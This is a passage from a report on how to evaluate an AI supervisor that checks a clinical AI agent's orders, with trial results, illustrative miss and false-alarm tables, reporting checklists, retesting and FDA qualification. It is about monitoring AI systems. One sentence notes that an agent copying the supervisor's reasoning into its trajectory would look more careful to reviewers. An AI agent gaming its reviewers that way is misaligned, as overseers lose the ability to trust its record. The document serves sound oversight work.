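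The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's trial arm. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event, also without knowing the arm, and a third decided the cases they couldn't settle.

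| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show that the tool reduced treatment failures. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients.

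The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. A plausible reason is that some clinics had many more patients in one arm than the other. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the tool's arm and 401 in the control arm. If clinics like that one had sicker patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. A hospital can limit this problem by randomizing separately within each clinic.

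The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They cite simulations suggesting that a trial of rare events such as hospitalization would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

The officers' records did improve. Reviewers assessed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool, but the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Evaluators of a supervisor face the same problem, because an agent that pastes the supervisor's reasoning into its trajectory will look more careful to reviewers.

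The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts.

| Panel's rating of the tool's output | Number |
|---|---:|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The advice was sound in 918 cases, but officers followed it fully in only 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Much of the potential benefit was therefore lost after the tool gave good advice. The review covered only red alerts, so it does not measure the problems the tool missed.

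Spillover may also have hidden some of the effect. Officers from both arms worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. A configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool, which affected 45 visits, and 306 visits involved more than one officer. The researchers expect that any such mixing made the arms look more alike.

Evaluators of a medical AI supervisor also have to trace each flag through to its effect on the patient, hide the study arm from the people who judge outcomes, and expect serious harm to be too rare for a small trial to measure. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because an AI makes different mistakes from a clinical officer and responds differently to advice. A hospital can program its agent to act on every flag, which would remove the gap between 918 and 195. But the agent would then also act on the 42 pieces of unsafe advice that a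 human could have ignored.

### Separating the supervisor from the agent in ADVOCATE

ADVOCATE's planned trials compare its clinical agent with usual care. If patients who get the agent do better, the supervisor may have prevented many errors, or the agent may have made so few that the supervisor hardly mattered. If they do worse, the agent may be unsafe, or the supervisor may be delaying good treatment. A two-arm trial can't show which explanation is right, because every patient who gets the agent also gets the supervisor.

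A third trial arm could test what the supervisor adds, as long as it used the same agent without the supervisor. Leaving the agent unchecked would be unethical, so clinicians in that arm would have to approve every order. The trial would then measure whether the supervisor is as safe as full human approval and how much clinician time it saves. That comparison would be useful to ARPA-H's program, which aims to move beyond having clinicians approve everything.

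If a third arm costs too much, the program could randomize individual flags for patients who already have the agent. The supervisor would always show its blocks and its warnings about severe harm, but it would withhold a random half of the less serious warnings. Evaluators could compare how many unsafe orders reached patients when the warning was shown and when it was withheld. An ethics committee would have to agree, and some of what clinicians learned from the warnings they saw would carry over to cases where the warning was withheld. The result would apply only to the less serious warnings, so the program would still need replays to estimate what the supervisor adds when an order could kill a patient.

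## Reporting the results and repeating the test after changes

A hospital deciding whether to use a supervisor usually sees a page or two of results, not the cases behind them, so a missing number can change the decision. The results also describe one version of the supervisor checking one version of the clinical agent. After either changes, the hospital needs to know which results still apply.

### A model results table

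The table gives results for the invented hospital's 10,000 actions. The hospital allows the supervisor three seconds to respond, and an action goes ahead if no answer arrives in time. The delays come from live use, not shadow mode.

| Result | Number | Out of | Rate or amount (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe actions flagged | 160 | 200 unsafe | 80% (74% to 85%) |
| Unsafe actions missed | 40 | 200 unsafe | 20% (15% to 26%) |
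| Safe actions passed | 9,506 | 9,800 safe | 97.0% (96.6% to 97.3%) |
| Safe actions flagged | 294 | 9,800 safe | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) |
| Severe unsafe actions (F to I) missed | 5 | 50 severe | 10% (3% to 22%) |
| Category E actions missed | 35 | 150 category E | 23% (17% to 31%) |
| Urgent safe actions blocked | 12 | 300 urgent safe | 4.0% (2.1% to 6.9%) |
| Other safe actions blocked | 82 | 9,500 other safe | 0.9% (0.7% to 1.1%) |
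| Treatment delay after an urgent block | 12 | 12 urgent blocks | Median 70 minutes (40 to 190), longest 9 hours |
| Actions whose label clinicians couldn't settle | 30 | 10,030 reviewed | 0.3% (0.2% to 0.4%) |
| Supervisor timeouts | 60 | 10,000 actions | 0.6% (0.5% to 0.8%) |
| Review time, at four minutes a flag | 454 flags | 10,000 actions | 30 hours (28 to 33) |
| Unsafe actions caught that existing rules missed | 70 | 90 missed by the rules | 78% (68% to 86%) |

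These intervals assume that the actions are independent. With five actions per patient and a within-patient correlation of 0.1, the interval for false alarms would be about 18% wider. The table also uses labels for every action, which few hospitals will have. If this hospital had relied on its audit of 600 passed actions, the table would show an estimated 48 misses and a sensitivity interval of 54% to 94%.

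A shorter table could mislead the hospital. Without the severity rows, the 80% result could come from a supervisor that missed 40 of the 50 severe actions and caught everything else. Without intervals, a supervisor that missed 1 of 50 severe actions would appear to meet the hospital's 2% limit, even though the interval for its miss rate would extend to 11%.

Developers may leave timeouts out of the results because they consider them technical faults. Suppose 4 of the 60 timed-out actions were unsafe. Dropping all 60 raises sensitivity only from 80% to 82% (160 of 196), but timeouts are probably most common for patients with long records, who tend to be sicker. The table should also include the rule for what happens after a timeout. If the system blocked those 60 actions instead of letting them through, it would stop 4 more unsafe actions, but inappropriate blocks would rise from 94 to 150.

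Without the unresolved row, readers can't tell that sensitivity might be as low as 73%. A hospital that saw only the first row would expect 160 extra catches, although its own rules already make 90 of them.

### Recording what was tested

A result is hard to interpret unless the evaluators identify both AI systems and the conditions of the test. The record for the example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
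|---|---|
| Clinical agent | Version 2.3, with its base model's exact version, its prompt and its list of tools |
| Supervisor | Version 1.4, with the same details; its base model comes from a different company |
| Threshold | Flags at a risk score of 0.30 or more, chosen on the tuning set |
| Evidence available | Tool calls and data returned by the record, but not the agent's reasoning |
| Cases | All actions from March 2 to April 20, 2026, for 2,000 patients; no planted errors |
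| Reference labels | Two clinicians, with a third to settle disagreements; none saw the supervisor's verdicts |
| Funding and interests | The hospital paid the reviewers; the developer supplied the supervisor free |
| Changes to the protocol | The time limit rose from two seconds to three before anyone saw results |

A product name isn't specific enough, because a vendor can change the model behind it. The last row matters because a change made after someone has seen the results could be an attempt to improve them. Readers can judge that only if the record includes the date of the change and the reason for it.

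### What the reporting guidelines cover

STARD-AI is a checklist for reporting studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 18 items that are new or modified from the 2015 version, which covers diagnostic tests in general. The checklist fits a supervisor by analogy, with the supervisor as the test, an unsafe action as the condition, and the clinicians' label as the reference standard.

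*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a copy that researchers completed for one study, lists what to report, including the software version, the cut-off and whether the researchers chose it in advance, the annotators' experience, blinding, missing and indeterminate results, the full cross-tabulation with intervals, funding, and commercial interests. Researchers should also state whether they stored the system's outputs for others to audit. In this copy, the entries for sample size, funding, commercial interests and stored outputs are blank, so a hospital should read the entries in a study's checklist rather than just confirm that it has one.

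Other researchers have also used STARD-AI beyond its original purpose. *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist* applies it to software that detects AI-written papers, and marks the item on severity as not applicable. That item is essential for a supervisor but insufficient, because it covers only how many severe cases the test set contained, not how many the supervisor missed.

DECIDE-AI is for a later stage, the first clinical evaluations of AI decision support, and has 17 AI-specific items and ten generic ones. The version reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* covers the intended users, the system's place in the care pathway, safety endpoints and human factors. It would be better suited to a supervisor's first weeks of live use than to a test on stored cases. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci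 D'Antonoli, Bluethgen et al., 2026) is a separate guideline for studies of large language models in general.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) writes guidance on using AI in healthcare. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists measures for testing agents, including errors of omission, variation between repeated runs, and the share of sessions with a complete trace. It also recommends checking whether users accept deliberately wrong recommendations. CHAI sorts escalations into reviews that policy requires, appropriate responses to risk or uncertainty, and rescues from a task the agent should have managed. It counts only the rescues as agent failures. A supervisor test needs a fourth group for false alarms.

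The closest measure to a supervisor evaluation is screening coverage, the share of an agent's outputs that a second layer screens. The example supervisor would score 99.4%, since it returned an answer for all but 60 actions. A supervisor that approved every action would score 100%. Screening coverage is worth reporting, but it doesn't measure whether the screening works. CHAI notes that the study it cites for this measure supports testing how well overseers detect errors, not setting a coverage target.

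A supervisor report therefore needs several details beyond the usual checklist entries:

- the versions of both AI systems, and whether they share a base model
- the evidence the supervisor could see
- what happens after a timeout or an unanswered escalation
- misses among the passed actions, by severity
- blocks of urgent actions, and how long treatment waited
- catches beyond those of the existing safeguards

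### Changes that make an earlier result out of date

A new clinical agent can make different errors, which can change the supervisor's sensitivity. In the earlier example, a shift toward omissions lowered sensitivity from 80% to 75% although the supervisor was the same. A new base model for the supervisor can make the old threshold unsuitable, because it may give the same cases higher or lower risk scores. A threshold of 0.30 that used to flag 454 actions might now flag 1,180, more than the reviewers can read.

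When guidelines change, the reference labels change too. Suppose the hospital shortens the accepted age of a potassium result from 14 days to 7, and 60 of the actions that the supervisor passed relied on results 8 to 14 days old. Those 60 actions were safe under the old policy but are now unsafe. If the supervisor still applies the old rule, it now misses 100 of 260 unsafe actions, so its sensitivity is 62%. Evaluators who rerun the old test without updating the labels will still get 80%.

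A different patient population can also change the result, even when both AI systems stay the same. If a new kidney clinic supplies 1,000 of every 10,000 actions, and the supervisor wrongly flags 15% of the safe actions there, false alarms rise from 294 to about 410 per 10,000 actions.

Small changes also need at least a short retest. A one-line edit to a prompt can alter many verdicts, and an interface update that drops the units from laboratory results can disable a rule. The hospital's contracts should require both vendors to announce changes in advance.

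### A retest in three stages

The first stage is a fixed regression set, a collection of cases that every new version has to review. It should contain every severe miss found so far, planted errors of each type, and safe actions that earlier versions wrongly flagged. CHAI suggests measuring the share of an agent's decision points that have a current set of regression tests. A supervisor's decision points would include each policy rule and each kind of verdict.

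Evaluators should compare versions case by case. Suppose the test set has 300 unsafe actions, and the old version caught 240 while the new one caught 246. The new version could have caught 21 actions that the old one missed, and missed 15 that the old one caught. If several of those 15 are severe, the hospital may be better off with the old version.

Some of the differences between results will be due to chance. CHAI cites a study in which an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. Running each case several times helps, but a supervisor that catches a particular overdose 90% of the time still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of catching it in five runs out of five.

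Developers become familiar with the regression set, so a good score on it means only that the update probably hasn't broken something that used to work. The second stage therefore uses fresh, locked cases, including errors by the current clinical agent. The old and new supervisors should both review these cases. Testing each version on different cases would require about 290 unsafe actions per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If both versions reviewed the same cases, about 155 unsafe actions would be enough, assuming 15% changed from caught to missed and 5% changed the other way.

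In the third stage, the new supervisor runs in shadow mode while the old one keeps control. Two weeks would produce about 2,800 actions, of which about 14 would be severe and unsafe. That is too few to measure severe misses, but two weeks is long enough to reveal frequent timeouts, missing data and a jump in the number of flags. Clinicians can read every action on which the two versions disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

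A vendor may retire the old model before the retest ends. The plan should cover this, for instance by having clinicians approve every medication order until the new version passes.

### Surveillance after deployment

Unannounced changes can also affect the supervisor, so testing has to continue during live use. The number of flags is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. The table compares the original results with the results of two different changes that produce the same number of flags.

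| Per 10,000 actions | Original | Safer agent | Weaker supervisor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe actions | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Supervisor's sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 41.5% |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 | 83 |
| False alarms | 294 | 297 | 294 |
| All flags | 454 | 377 | 377 |
| Precision | 35% | 21% | 22% |
| Missed failures | 40 | 20 | 117 |
| Misses expected among 1,200 randomly chosen passes | 5.0 | 2.5 | 14.6 |

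Flags fall by 17% whether the agent makes half as many errors or the supervisor misses nearly three times as many, and precision falls by almost the same amount in both cases. A random audit of the passed actions can show which happened.

Reading 100 passed actions a month would take one clinician about 12 hours, plus time for second readings to remove labeling errors. The audit reacts slowly, though. In a normal quarter, the 300 readings would contain about one miss. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds four or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 4% of normal quarters, but it will have only about a 50% chance of noticing the weaker supervisor in a given quarter.

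Hospitals therefore also need faster checks. Running the regression set every week on a test copy of the live system can reveal that a vendor has changed a model without notice. Clinicians can also read a larger share of the passed orders that could cause severe harm. Hospitals should report the number of timeouts and of each type of order beside the flag rate, because flags also fall when the supervisor stops responding or the agent writes fewer prescriptions.

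In ADVOCATE, ARPA-H wants the supervisor to watch for declining performance in the clinical agent, keep audit logs and send useful data to regulators. It also asks health systems how they will use the supervisor to measure the agent's effectiveness. But errors the supervisor misses won't appear in its logs, so those measurements need an independent random audit too.

ARPA-H also expects both agents to receive remote updates during the final trials. If the supervisor changes three times in 15 months, the trial's overall result will be an average over four versions, and the version that hospitals eventually use might have been in the trial for only a few weeks. Reporting results by version would at least show how much evidence there is for each one.

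### What FDA qualification certifies

ARPA-H requires the supervisor's developers to seek FDA qualification as a medical device development tool (MDDT), which is used to assess the safety, effectiveness or performance of a medical device. Under FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), qualification means that the agency can rely on the tool's results for a specified purpose, called the context of use. Manufacturers may then use those results as evidence about their own devices, and FDA's reviewers should accept the tool for that purpose without checking its suitability again.

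The program is voluntary and has two phases. The developer first proposes a context of use, performance criteria and a plan for collecting evidence, and FDA aims to respond in about 90 days. The developer then submits the evidence. If FDA qualifies the tool, it publishes a summary of the evidence and the tool's limitations. FDA's usual examples are laboratory models, biomarker tests and measures of patients' health, but the agency accepts proposals for any tool that assesses a device.

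For a supervisor, the context of use might be estimating how often a clinical agent proposes unsafe actions. Its flag rate alone would be a poor estimate. With 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the example supervisor flags 4.5% of actions from an agent that is unsafe 2% of the time, and 3.4% from an agent that is unsafe 0.5% of the time. A fourfold difference in safety looks like a difference of about a third. Evaluators can correct for this:

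estimated unsafe share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first agent, this gives (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.77, or 2%. The correction works only if the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new agent, and the evidence for qualification would have to show that they are.

Qualification is different from clearance or approval, which FDA requires before companies can sell many medical devices. Qualification doesn't certify that a supervisor is safe to control patients' treatment, that its miss rate meets a hospital's limit, or that it works outside its context of use. FDA says a tool intended to aid diagnosis or treatment in clinical settings would probably be a device and not an MDDT, though some tools have both uses. ADVOCATE's supervisor will decide whether a treatment change can proceed, so it may need separate authorization for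 that role even if FDA qualifies it as a measuring tool.

ADVOCATE requires its supervisor to work for any disease, which makes qualification harder because FDA says a tool for many types of device may need more evidence than a tool for one. FDA can also re-evaluate a qualification if the basis for it changes. A new base model could well be such a change, but the guidance sets no retesting schedule for software that its developer keeps updating.
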